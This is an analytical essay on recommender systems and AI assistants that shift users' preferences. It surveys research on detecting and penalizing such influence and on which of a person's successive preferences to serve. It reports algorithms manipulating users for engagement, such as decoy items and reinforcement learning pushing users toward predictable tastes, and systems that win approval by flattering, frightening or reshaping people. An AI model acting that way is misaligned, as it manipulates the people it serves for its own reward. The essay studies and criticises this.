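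Zhu and colleagues define manipulation broadly enough to include both cases. They say a system manipulates a user if the user's preferences change during the interaction and the platform gains from the change. They also assume that behavior reveals what a person prefers at that moment, so a click that depends on the other items in the list counts as a changed preference. One algorithm exploited people's tendency to choose an item when a similar but worse one is beside it. A shop can do the same with an overpriced jacket, possibly without changing the customer's taste in jackets.

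In the tests, algorithms that accounted for how items in a list affect each other tended to get more clicks but a smaller share of those clicks on favorites. Algorithms that used people's recent history also caused larger shifts in preferences over repeated sessions. These results are a reason not to treat a higher click rate as proof that an algorithm understands people better. But the users were all simulated, some from hand-written rules and some from models fitted to data, and nobody can show a real person every item in a large catalog before the service begins.

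### Predicting what a new recommender would do to people

In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, tried to do without that initial survey. They wanted to estimate people's preferences from ordinary records of what a site offered and what users chose, and then predict how a recommender nobody had used yet would change those preferences.

The model represents a user's preferences at step t as a *vector*, a list of numbers u_t, and each item as a vector x of the same length. The item's value to the user is the dot product u_t · x, which is high when the two vectors point in the same direction. The site observes only the menu of items it offered and the item the user picked, not u_t itself.

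To get from picks to preferences, the method needs a *choice model*, a rule for how people with given preferences choose. Carroll and colleagues assume that the probability of picking an item is proportional to

(the item's share of the menu) × e^(β u_t · x)

where β again reflects how reliably people pick what they value most. Suppose two items are equally common and are worth 0.8 and 0.2 to the user. With β at 1, the user picks the better one 65% of the time. With β at 4, that rises to 92%.

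The researchers then train a neural network on past menus and choices. For each user, the network assigns probabilities to possible next preferences. The choice model turns these into a prediction of the user's next choice, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the choices users made. The training data doesn't include users' actual preferences, so the network learns whatever preferences would best explain the choices if the choice model were right.

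To test a new recommender, Carroll and colleagues have it offer a menu to this model of the user. They draw a set of preferences from the network's estimate, use the choice model to simulate a pick, add the pick to the user's history, and repeat. After many runs, they can forecast how the new recommender would change people's preferences. Since earlier recommenders may already have changed the users in the records, they also describe how to infer a user's initial preferences from later behavior, and then replay the user's history with a different recommender from the start.

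### Safe shifts and the penalized recommender

Forecasting a change doesn't show whether it is bad, so Carroll and colleagues define *safe shifts*, courses of preference change that they consider reasonably safe, and treat large departures from them as a reason to investigate. One is no change at all, with the user keeping their initial preferences u_0. The other is the course preferences would take if the site recommended items at random, which is meant to approximate how they would develop naturally.

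They build these into the recommender's goal by valuing every chosen item three times. With r for the value of the items that the user picks, the *penalized objective* is to maximize

r(u_t) + ν₁ r(u_0) + ν₂ r(u_t^random)

Here u_t is the preferences the user has developed under the recommender being trained, and u_t^random is those they would have developed under random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the two baselines count, and in the experiments all three terms counted equally. A recommender that changes someone's tastes and then serves the new ones well will score high on the r(u_t) term but low on the other two.

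Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users because only a simulation let them look up the users' true preferences. The table shows the total value of the items users picked, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Recommender | By the preferences it induced | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
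| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning scored highest when its recommendations were judged by the preferences users ended up with. The same items had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. This matches the last row of Alice's table, except that here the simulation can show how the earlier person would have rated the items. The myopic recommender also moved users away from their initial preferences, but less far.

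The penalty raised the score by users' initial preferences to 6.21 but lowered the score by their induced preferences from 7.49 to 5.28. That is a drop of about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight, but a company that depends on engagement would notice it. The penalized system also served users' initial preferences better than the ones they had by then. Which preferences should count is a separate question, but a user might reasonably complain that the system was serving preferences they no longer had.

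The penalized system's scores in the three columns add up to about 16, compared with 6.3 for ordinary reinforcement learning. But the penalized system was trained to maximize this total, so the individual columns are more informative.

The researchers also deliberately designed the simulation to reward influence. It represents a preference as an angle on a circle, and all users started near 130 degrees. The researchers set β to 1 around 80 degrees and 4 around 270 degrees, so that users would choose much more consistently if their preferences moved to around 270 degrees than if they moved to around 80. In the example with two items, raising β from 1 to 4 raises the average value of a pick from 0.59 to 0.75, although the items and the user's preferences stay the same. The simulated users also tended to adopt preferences that would be easier to satisfy given what they expected the site to offer.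 The researchers therefore assumed Russell's claim that predictable users are more profitable, and tested whether the method could detect and restrain a recommender that acts on this incentive.

### Where the estimates can go wrong

The most basic difficulty is that choices alone don't determine preferences. In the choice model, β and the difference in value between two items appear only as a product. A user who values one item 1.2 more than another picks it 77% of the time if β is 1, and so does a user who values it only 0.3 more if β is 4. If someone's clicks become more concentrated, their taste may have grown stronger, or they may have become better at finding what they always liked (a higher β). The records look the same either way, so the answer depends on what the researchers assumed about β.

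Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that some assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable. Their estimates held up fairly well when they deliberately used a wrong choice model. A wrong model also tended to predict choices less accurately, which gives researchers a way to notice the mistake. But this check can't decide between two accounts of a person that predict the same choices.

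True preferences are available only in a simulation, which gives some idea of how far estimates of them can be off. For ordinary reinforcement learning, the true gap between the score by induced preferences and the score by initial preferences was 7.57. The trained network estimated it at 4.30, missing over two-fifths of the gap. It also estimated the items' score by initial preferences at 1.28, when the true score was just below zero. But it ranked the recommenders correctly. A penalized recommender trained only on the network's imitation users also did well with the original simulated users, scoring 5.48 by induced preferences and 5.61 by initial ones. The method may therefore be good enough to choose between two systems even when it understates how much either one changes people.

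Random recommendations are a questionable substitute for having no recommender. Someone without a recommender would search, browse, or ask a friend. A random feed still draws on the site's own catalog, so if 70% of the videos are celebrity gossip, most of what it shows will be gossip, and any taste for gossip that people pick up will count as natural. Carroll and colleagues would have preferred to compare against a user who could take in all the content and choose freely, but nobody can collect data from such a person. *To Recommend or Not* (2022) notes that recommenders' effects are hard to measure in general because there is no credible world without them to compare against, and it turns to models of how people are matched with items.

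Finally, the penalty applies to any departure from the two baselines, even a welcome one. If a music service introduces someone to jazz and they come to love it, the jazz will score low by their initial preferences, and random recommendations might never have led them to it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach will sometimes penalize harmless systems. They also say they don't want a recommender that acts to keep people's preferences fixed, which is what optimizing for initial preferences alone would produce.

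### From records to experiments

The next step is to try such methods on records of real people, but those records rarely show what caused a change. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) learned descriptions of users from a dataset about books. When a reader moved from one category of book to another, the learned description moved by a similar amount, which suggests that the model can follow changes in behavior. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), however, the 2023 paper is mainly about shifts with outside causes, such as a change in a person's circumstances, and not necessarily those caused by recommendations.

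*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) asked whether Amazon's book recommender had made it harder over time for readers to change their preferences. But the researchers had only a biased fraction of the data that the recommender uses. Without a comparison group, it's also hard to separate the recommender's effect from other changes in readers' lives.

An experiment with an unexposed group solves that part of the problem. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's campaign to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities encouraging viewers to rest, but only for a randomly chosen group of users. Their late-night use rose by 14.75% compared with the control group during the campaign and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the boost ended.

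These users may have acquired a taste for celebrity videos, or the recommender may have detected a taste they already had. Luo and colleagues favor the second explanation. Before the campaign, the recommender showed some users too little celebrity content to learn whether they liked it. The boost provided the missing data, and the recommender continued to use it.

To test this, they split the number of videos played in each category into two parts:

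videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that users played

Recommendations shifted most toward the categories most closely related to celebrity entertainment, as one would expect if the system had updated its estimate of these users' interests. But users also became more likely to play what it recommended in almost every category, whether or not the category was closely related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues think the system had become better at picking videos within each category. However, a more willing viewer would also play a larger share of the recommendations, so this part of the formula can't distinguish a better service from a change in the person.

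Two further findings give some evidence against a change in the users. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, showed no significant effect. The boost also changed only about 0.25% of the videos recommended to these users each day, which seems too little to change anyone's tastes much. The researchers concede that they can't fully rule out a stronger general attachment to the platform. Comparison with the control group shows that the campaign caused the extra viewing, but not whether the lasting difference was in the users or in the recommender's knowledge of them, because both could have changed.

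Some companies look for changes in users by tracking how the gap between two groups changes over time. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment with about 300,000 users in each group, in which one group saw a special page the first time they opened an updated application. The effect on page views shrank quickly and disappeared by the end of the third week. Since the two versions were otherwise the same, the change in the gap is reasonable evidence about how users adapted. The same method would be misleading for the sleep campaign, because the recommender was also learning and could have widened or narrowed the gap by itself.

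*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes Google's efforts to measure a lasting change in people directly. The researchers wanted to know whether exposure to search ads makes users more inclined to interact with ads later (ads sightedness) or less inclined (ads blindness). This change in behavior may involve no change in values, since someone may ignore ads because they have learned that the ads are rarely useful. Still, the work shows that a large company can try to measure a change in its users separately from the immediate effect of a new design.

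For a recommender, the cleanest comparison would be to have users of the old and new versions rate the same items after the experiment. Suppose people with a new film recommender rate their films at 4.1 stars on average, while people with the old one give theirs 3.7. The researchers then show everyone the same twenty films, which nobody has seen before, without predicted ratings. If both groups give these films 3.5 stars on average, the new recommender was probably just finding better films. If its users give them 3.9 while the others give them 3.5, the people themselves now differ, at least in how they rate.

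Asking people to choose between pairs of films would help show why their ratings differ. Someone who has only become more generous with stars will still choose the same films, whereas someone whose tastes have changed may choose others. This test would not detect one kind of real change, though, because someone who has come to enjoy every film more would also rank them in the same order.

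## Which of a person's successive preferences should the system satisfy?

Suppose such tests show that Alice's tastes really have changed. She earlier told her assistant to refuse fast food, but now she wants a burger, so whatever the assistant orders for dinner will go against one of these preferences. Most training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed, which hides the choice between earlier and current ones. Carroll and colleagues, who devised the Alice example, built a mathematical model that makes this choice explicit. They compared eight ways of making it and found faults in all of them.

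### A model in which the standard changes

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning problem as a *Markov decision process*. When the system takes an action a in state s, the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. A fixed function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward for each step. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over the horizon, H.

A *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* adds the person's evaluative state, θ. Two parts of the model change:

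T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

R_θ(s, a, s′)

T is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′, given where both are now and what the system does. The system's action therefore helps determine how the person will judge things next. R_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each evaluative state, so the same event can have several values. A viewer may judge a recommended film one way that evening and another way a year later, and might have judged it a third way without the service.

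Carroll and colleagues argue that treating θ as part of the state and writing a single reward function, R(s, θ, a), does not avoid the choice. The most natural reading of this formula scores each step by the person's judgment at that step, which is already one answer to the question. They also prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can reproduce any rule for scoring whole courses of events, provided the state records the full history and the whole score arrives at the end. The existing mathematics can therefore handle any answer, but somebody has to choose the answer first.

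Sometimes nobody needs to choose. If a traveler's taste in music keeps changing but she always wants the cheapest train ticket, a booking system can serve every version of her at once. A problem is *normatively ambiguous* when this is impossible, meaning that no single policy π gives the highest value of

E_π[R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + … + R_θ(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)]

for every θ that the person could reach under some policy. The subscript θ stays the same throughout the sum, so each possible self judges the whole course of events, including the parts that other selves live through.

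### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system chooses at each step between showing Bob conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing, which leaves him in his original state of mind or returns him to it. The original Bob values showing the content at -100 per step and doing nothing at 10, while the altered Bob values them at 100 and -100. The original Bob therefore wants the system never to show the content, and the altered Bob wants it always to show it, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

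The table gives the totals when Bob starts out in his original state.

| Whose judgment counts | What the system does | 2 steps | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at each step (real-time) | Always pushes | 0 | 100 | 800 |
| | Does nothing | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| Bob at the start (initial) | Always pushes | −200 | −300 | −1,000 |
| | Does nothing | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| Bob at the end (final) | Always pushes | 200 | 300 | 1,000 |
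| | Does nothing | 20 | 30 | 100 |

Under real-time evaluation, the first push scores −100 because the original Bob receives it. Each later push scores 100 because the altered Bob receives it. Pushing therefore scores less than doing nothing over two steps, and more from three steps onward. Alice's fast food overtook the healthy meals in the same way. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about long horizons. Under final evaluation, even a single push scores 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing, because the altered Bob judges it.

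Under real-time evaluation, either version of Bob can change which policy scores higher by changing his numbers. A defender of the method could say that the original Bob, if he really minded becoming a conspiracy theorist, would set the penalty for the first push much higher than 100. Over ten steps, any penalty above 800 would make doing nothing the better policy. But if the original Bob may choose his numbers with the outcome in mind, so may the altered Bob. If the original Bob sets the penalty at 801, the altered Bob can raise his own figure from 100 to 101 per push, and pushing again scores higher, by 108 to 100. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, and nothing in the model prevents either Bob from raising his numbers further.

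Real-time evaluation adds up numbers from different selves as if they were on the same scale. In another of the paper's examples, a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, the same person rates them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer to be left alone, so the case isn't normatively ambiguous. Yet over ten steps, real-time evaluation favors influencing the person nine times and then stopping, because the altered self rates both options higher. That course scores 185, while leaving the person alone scores 50. Both selves judge it worse than being left alone. The original self values it at 5, against 50, and the altered self values it at 205, against 250.

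Someone who thinks happiness is what matters might accept this result and say that the influenced person is better off. That view is coherent, but it relies on a claim about welfare that the ratings can't establish. The person might give higher ratings because they are happier or because, like the recalibrated patients, they now use the scale differently.

### Eight candidate objectives

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Why it appeals | How it fails |
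|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | They are the one living through it | Rewards changes that raise later scores |
| Final | The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Permits any change that ends in approval |
| Initial | The person at the start | Seems to remove any reason to change them | Lock-in, or lasting unhappiness |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Leaves room for ordinary development | Gives up on helping people develop further; can still reward influence |
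| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, using only policies that leave their development as it would have been | Rules out influence | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, one step ahead | Ignores later gains from changing them | Some influence pays immediately; the system is less capable |
| Privileged | One chosen self, perhaps an idealized one | Works well if the choice is right | Somebody has to justify the choice, and serving that self can still change the person |
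| Unambiguous desirability | Every self the person could become | Nobody is worse off by any self's judgment | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems reflect some of these choices. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks is closest to the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to the final objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, so their judgment reflects any influence it has had on them. The penalized recommender described earlier partly followed the natural-shifts objective, because it also scored items by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations.

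These matches hold only under idealized assumptions, for instance that the system's records reveal each person's evaluative state. A real reward model learns from many people at different times, so it probably blends their judgments in proportions nobody chose.

The choice also arises in tests of chatbots. *HorizonBench* (2026) checks whether a model keeps up with users whose preferences change. In one of its invented histories, a restaurant fire and the community's rebuilding effort lead a user who liked a serene tone to prefer a joyful one, with practical steps first. Later, nervous about a debate the next day, the user asks for a jolt of confidence. All five replies offered suit the moment, but the benchmark marks the one with a three-step plan as correct and includes one in the user's original style as a deliberate wrong answer. Following the current preference makes sense when a fire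 has changed it. If the assistant itself had changed the preference, the same scoring would reward it for going along with its own influence.

### Serving the earlier self

The initial objective seems like a simple way to stop the system from influencing the person. If the system's score depends only on what the person wanted at the start, changing the person later shouldn't raise it. This works when Bob is in his original state, and the system leaves him alone.

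But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences. Under the same objective, the system will keep showing him conspiracy content. If he drifts back to his original state of mind, the system will push him out of it again, even though he no longer wants that. This is called *lock-in*. Learning his preferences afresh every few months might not help, because if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to stay one.

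Training a system on a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in, even in cases less dramatic than belief in a conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on what he wanted at the outset. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

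Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study lock-in across a population. The three researchers, from Google DeepMind, represent each person's values as a point V and the assistant's picture of those values as a point M. A third point, E, stands for the values that best suit current social conditions. At each step, the assistant updates its picture:

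new M = (1 − λ)M + λV

The person's values, meanwhile, change by

α(M − V) + w(E − V)

plus the influence of friends and some random exploration. A higher λ means that the assistant learns faster. The term with α is the assistant's pull on the person toward the values it has on record, and the term with w is what the person learns from experience.

Suppose conditions move steadily at speed v. If we leave out friends and random exploration, these rules imply that the person ends up trailing behind E by a constant distance of

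(v/w)(1 + α/λ)

Without an assistant, α is 0 and the distance is v/w. If the assistant pulls three times as strongly as it learns (for example, α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1), the person falls four times as far behind. They may be satisfied and not notice that they and the assistant have both fallen behind, because in this model people's trust in the assistant depends on how close M is to V, not on E. The researchers call this a trust trap.

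The model assumes that the assistant always pulls people toward their past, which makes lock-in happen, and that there is always a best set of values for them to have, which makes lock-in bad. Both assumptions are open to dispute, and the equations can't show how strongly real assistants pull. Tomašev and colleagues favor assistants that adapt more readily, which reduces the lag in this model. But an assistant that quickly adopts whatever its user now wants will also adopt changes that it caused. This moves it from something like the initial objective toward the real-time objective, which turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The problem doesn't appear in the model because the assistant never chooses its actions to win approval.

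### The reluctant poet

Optimizing the initial objective can also change the person whose preferences it is supposed to protect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing to pursue this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate the life.

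By Derek's initial judgment, the assistant should never stop urging him to write. He then becomes a different man who rates his life at −10 at every step for as long as it continues. Carroll and colleagues show that in such examples, the later self can be arbitrarily miserable without affecting the score. The natural-shifts objective leads to the same bad advice because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so his ambitious self's judgment is the one that counts.

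A second case involves fear. A man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. By his initial judgment, the shortfall of 1 has disappeared, but once he is anxious, he rates the same situation at −5.

Many people would choose a hard life as a poet and stand by the choice, so these cases don't show that ambitions should always give way to comfort. But Derek doesn't stand by his choice once he is living that life, and the initial objective gives this no weight.

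### Serving the later self

The main reason to trust a person's final judgment is that people often understand an experience better once it is over. A student who resented a strict piano teacher may be grateful ten years later, and we would usually take the gratitude more seriously than the resentment. But under the final objective, a later judgment counts however it came about. A system that flatters, frightens or exhausts the person still receives the maximum score if the person approves of the whole experience at the end.

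The objective even rewards a system for choosing which version of the person will judge it. In Derek's case, the best policy under final evaluation is to keep him writing poetry until the last step and then stop encouraging him, so that his old ambition returns before he judges the result. He then approves of the years he spent writing poetry, even though he hated them at the time.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers the same choice for people whose moral judgments, collected to train an AI system, change over time. It leaves open whether to follow the latest judgments, earlier ones or some combination. If the later decisions reflect well-formed preferences, the system should follow them. If people's views are still forming, researchers may need to show them more cases and wait. In this account, the reason to trust a later judgment is that the person has thought more carefully, which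 researchers would have to check because a later date doesn't guarantee it.

One compromise is to average the judgments of a person's successive selves. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of past, present and future values. In Bob's ten-step case, if the final Bob's judgment gets weight p and the initial Bob's gets 1 − p, pushing scores 2,000p − 1,000 and doing nothing scores 100. With equal weights the system leaves Bob alone, but it pushes him if the final Bob's weight is above 0.55. Averaging also requires assuming, as real-time evaluation does, that a point from one self is worth the same as a point from another.

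### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues' own cautious proposal avoids comparing one self's points with another's. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every self that the person could become rates it at least as high as they rate the system doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

EU_θ(π) is the expected total that policy π earns as judged by θ. Inaction always passes this test, so a second condition keeps the system from being idle when it could help. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one with no passing alternative that some self likes more and no self likes less.

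The rule works well when the selves disagree about what is best but agree about what is worst. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each future self would prefer the career it ended up with, but all of Taylor's selves think that staying stuck is worst. The rule therefore allows the system to encourage either career. It gives no basis for choosing between them, so the system's arbitrary choice will decide which of those selves Taylor becomes.

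The rule would also let Alice's assistant improve her meals, but would forbid it from changing her. Suppose the guilt-free Alice rates dull healthy meals at 2 and good healthy meals at 5, while the earlier Alice rated them 5 and 8. Both prefer the good ones, so the assistant may look for better recipes. It may not order fast food, because the earlier Alice rated that at 1.

The rule permits nothing for Bob, because every push replaces a gain of 10 with a loss of 100 by his original judgment, so the original Bob vetoes it. Any other self the person could become might also veto an action, including selves that the system could create only by treating the person badly. A more persuasive system can produce more kinds of people, so the rule restricts it more. That may be sensible, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system can do nothing unambiguously good, its developers should reconsider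 whether to build it. But the same rule could stop a capable tutor from teaching because some reachable version of the pupil would rather have stayed ignorant.

*Constructive Alignment*, which builds on this framework, objects that the rule makes alignment trivial because inaction always satisfies it. This is slightly too strong, since inaction passes the first condition but can fail the second, as it does for Taylor. The objection is more convincing as a prediction about practice, because someone who uses an assistant every day for years could change in many different ways, and their possible future selves are unlikely to agree on much.

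The rule also permits some influence that looks wrong, such as frightening the man who drinks too little. Each of his possible selves thinks drinking two units is better than drinking one. The anxiety comes with being a certain self, so when that self compares frightening him with leaving him alone, the anxiety counts equally against both policies and cancels out. Every self therefore approves of the scare, even though the man feels worse at almost every step than if the assistant had left him alone. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

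Finally, the rule needs a definition of doing nothing. A feed has to show something, whereas a chatbot can stay silent. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues define the default as what a site ranked by users' upvotes would show, and they concede that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### The same numbers for corruption and growth

In another of the paper's examples, Diana is lying on the couch, tired, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then values nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. When energetic, she approves of being nudged even at times when she is tired and doesn't want it.

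Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, and the actions have the same effects, so only the story differs. Many people would say that the system should leave Bob alone, and at least some of them would say that it should nudge Diana. A rule based only on the numbers and transitions can't support both judgments, because it must treat the two cases alike. The system would influence both Bob and Diana under real-time evaluation, and neither under initial evaluation. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has a correct answer, it may not be possible to find it from the formal structure alone.

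The argument works only if the two cases have different answers, and the paper acknowledges that nudging a tired woman who wants to be left alone may be paternalistic. A reader who thinks the trainer should respect her wishes can apply one rule to both cases. But to reject the general conclusion, that reader would also have to deny that any welcome change of heart has the same structure as an unwelcome one. Education, therapy and recovery from addiction are possible examples of welcome changes that do.

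An engineer who knows about both cases can write a separate rule for each. This is much harder for a social media feed, where any post might draw someone toward a hobby, a travel destination or a political party, and nobody can list all the possible changes in advance.

The more serious objection is that Bob and Diana look alike only because the model leaves so much out. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result partly depends on these omissions. They doubt that developers could ever collect everything relevant, but the objection suggests looking for a tie-breaker in the information the model omits.

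### Preferences about one's own preferences

Diana may lie on the couch and wish she enjoyed exercise, and the original Bob does not want to become a conspiracy theorist. These are *meta-preferences*, and the model cannot express them directly because R_θ scores actions and events in the world but does not separately score a change from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring those changes too. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) argues more broadly that people care about how events unfold, beyond any single step. It notes that dynamic-reward processes resemble *reward machines*, a formal device that lets the reward depend on what has happened so far. A survey, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), likewise describes work that judges each party's satisfaction over a whole course of events.

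Once the model includes meta-preferences, Bob's and Diana's cases no longer have the same structure, because Diana's own wish supports the nudge, while none of Bob's original preferences support the push. So the claim that mathematics can't separate corruption from growth holds for descriptions that record only what each self likes, but not for every possible description of a person.

But meta-preferences are also part of θ, so a system can change them too. The altered Bob may believe he now sees more clearly, be grateful for the change, and never want to go back. Alice started with an explicit meta-preference when she told the assistant to refuse her later requests, but the later Alice cancelled it. Asking which Alice's meta-preference should count repeats the original question, this time about meta-preferences. Meta-preferences settle the question when the earlier and later selves share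 them, or when everyone agrees that the earlier self's should govern, but the model can't provide that agreement.

How the system uses a meta-preference also matters. Suppose the original Bob's objection to being changed enters the real-time sum as a one-time penalty of 1,000. Pushing then scores 100H − 1,200 over H steps, while doing nothing scores 10H. Doing nothing scores higher when H is 13 or less, but from 14 steps on, the altered Bob's approval outweighs the penalty.

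*Constructive Alignment* avoids this by treating meta-preferences as constraints, ruling out any policy that violates them, however much reward it would earn. The paper proposes five such constraints, and their results differ greatly across the three stories.

*Reflective endorsement* requires that the person have few complaints about how things went, judging by their preferences at the end. The altered Bob has no complaints, so this constraint has the same weakness as the final objective. *Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's immediate wants and their deeper values. Alice's assistant could satisfy it either by helping her eat better or by talking her out of caring about her health.

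*Bounded influence* protects Bob by capping how far and how fast a person's preferences may move from where they would have gone under a baseline policy. A tight cap would also stop Diana's trainer if the baseline were no trainer. *Constructive Alignment* allows other baselines, such as a human tutor in education, and a human trainer would presumably nudge Diana too. Which stories count as growth would then depend on the choice of baseline.

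*Epistemic integrity* comes closest to separating the stories. It forbids a system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences, which rules out influencing Bob with conspiracy theories but allows nudging Diana to exercise. The constraint works in these cases because it depends on a fact outside the person, such as whether the theories are true. For the same reason, it can't help with the version of Alice who knows exactly what fast food does to her and has stopped minding.

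The fifth constraint, *empowerment under uncertainty*, requires the system to keep a person's future options open when it isn't sure what they want. That would discourage lock-in, though the system still has to judge which options are worth preserving. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that these constraints reflect normative choices and are not the only reasonable ones.

A more radical response is to stop trying to choose among a person's successive preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) disputes the assumption that AI systems should be aligned with anyone's preferences. It proposes aligning a system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having everyone affected negotiate those standards. On this view, Diana's trainer is allowed to nudge her because that is a trainer's job, within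 limits that trainers and clients have agreed on. Bob's feed must not show him conspiracy theories if the agreed standards for feeds rule that out, whatever the altered Bob would prefer.

Role standards add information that the bare model lacks, and professions such as medicine have long relied on them without a theory of changing selves. They also make it harder for a system to gain by changing one user's preferences, since that wouldn't change the standard. But the people who negotiate the standards use these systems too. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* points out that AI systems could shift a whole group's preferences by changing enough of its members or by affecting who belongs to it.

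## Does the changed person's approval justify the change?

The altered Bob is grateful to the system that made him a conspiracy theorist, and the later Alice enjoys her burgers without guilt. A company that had changed its users in these ways could defend itself with a short argument:

1. What is good for a person is getting what they prefer.
2. The changed person prefers what they now have to what they would otherwise have had.
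3. So the change did them no wrong.

The claim about the changed person is often true. In the invented scores used earlier, the later Alice rates fast food at 9 and good healthy meals at 5. The problem is with the claim about what is good for people, which doesn't specify which preferences count when they change. Alice's score rose from 8 to 9 by the preferences she had at each meal, but fell from 8 to 1 by her earlier ones. Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to the question of which preferences count, and each had faults.

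One way to save the argument is to deny that Alice's basic preferences changed. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety, but has wanted physical pleasure all along. Perhaps Alice similarly always wanted to feel content. But she asked for help with her health. The idea is even harder to apply to someone who never wanted children and then adopts one. Pettigrew can't identify anything that such a person preferred throughout.

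The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because you can wrong someone without making them worse off. If a neighbor repaints your front door while you are away and you come to love the color, that doesn't mean the neighbor had any right to do it.

### Wants that grow as people satisfy them

In *The Dependence Effect*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) attacked a similar argument about consumer goods. The usual case for treating higher production as urgent, even in a rich country, was that people want the goods and economists have no business judging their wants. Galbraith replied that this argument fails if producing the goods also creates the wants. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a craving for silk shirts or kitchenware. We would applaud his efforts to find the shirts, but if he had bred the demons himself and each purchase stirred them up further,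 he might do better with fewer demons.

Galbraith called this the *dependence effect*, a term that covers both wants created by advertising and wants people form by seeing what their neighbors have. Suppose someone has ten wants, all satisfied. Advertising gives her five more, and the factory satisfies those too. In a survey, she would now report fifteen satisfied wants instead of ten, even though she had no unmet wants to begin with. Galbraith concluded that people may be no better off when production is higher.

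Galbraith also drew a much stronger conclusion. In the 1998 edition of *The Affluent Society*, he ends the chapter by claiming that goods nobody would want without advertising have zero utility apart from that advertising.

Friedrich Hayek, another economist, answered in a 1961 essay, *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, which *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025) reprints. Hayek agreed that people learn most of their wants from others, and thought that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. But he argued that if learning a want from others made it unimportant, literature would be worthless, since people didn't want novels until novels existed. Schools set out to give pupils a taste for literature and even employ writers to do it, and few people object.

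This refutes Galbraith's stronger conclusion, because a want can come from the producer and still be worth having. His narrower point still holds. A teacher who gave her pupils a taste for Jane Austen would defend herself by explaining what is good about the novels. Pointing out that the pupils now want to read them would do little to justify what she did, because she could say the same if she had given them a taste for celebrity gossip. So a system's having created the want it satisfies counts neither for nor against it.

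Hayek's defense of advertising also relies on competition. He argued that each producer competes with all the others to shape what people want, and that the example of friends and neighbors matters more than any one producer. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could determine what consumers want. A personalized feed comes closer to this than an advertiser did in 1961, since one company chooses most of what a user sees in a session, including whose example they see. But the experiments on real feeds found effects far too small to count as determining what anyone wants.

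### Wants that shrink to fit

People also stop wanting things they can't have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour, and stops wanting them. Philosophers call the result an *adaptive preference*. Elster worried that people with few options may be satisfied only because they have given up wanting anything else. He distinguished this from a deliberate effort to want less, because the fox doesn't notice what is happening to him. On the company's argument, a gardener who hung the grapes out of reach would have done the fox no wrong once the fox had stopped wanting them.

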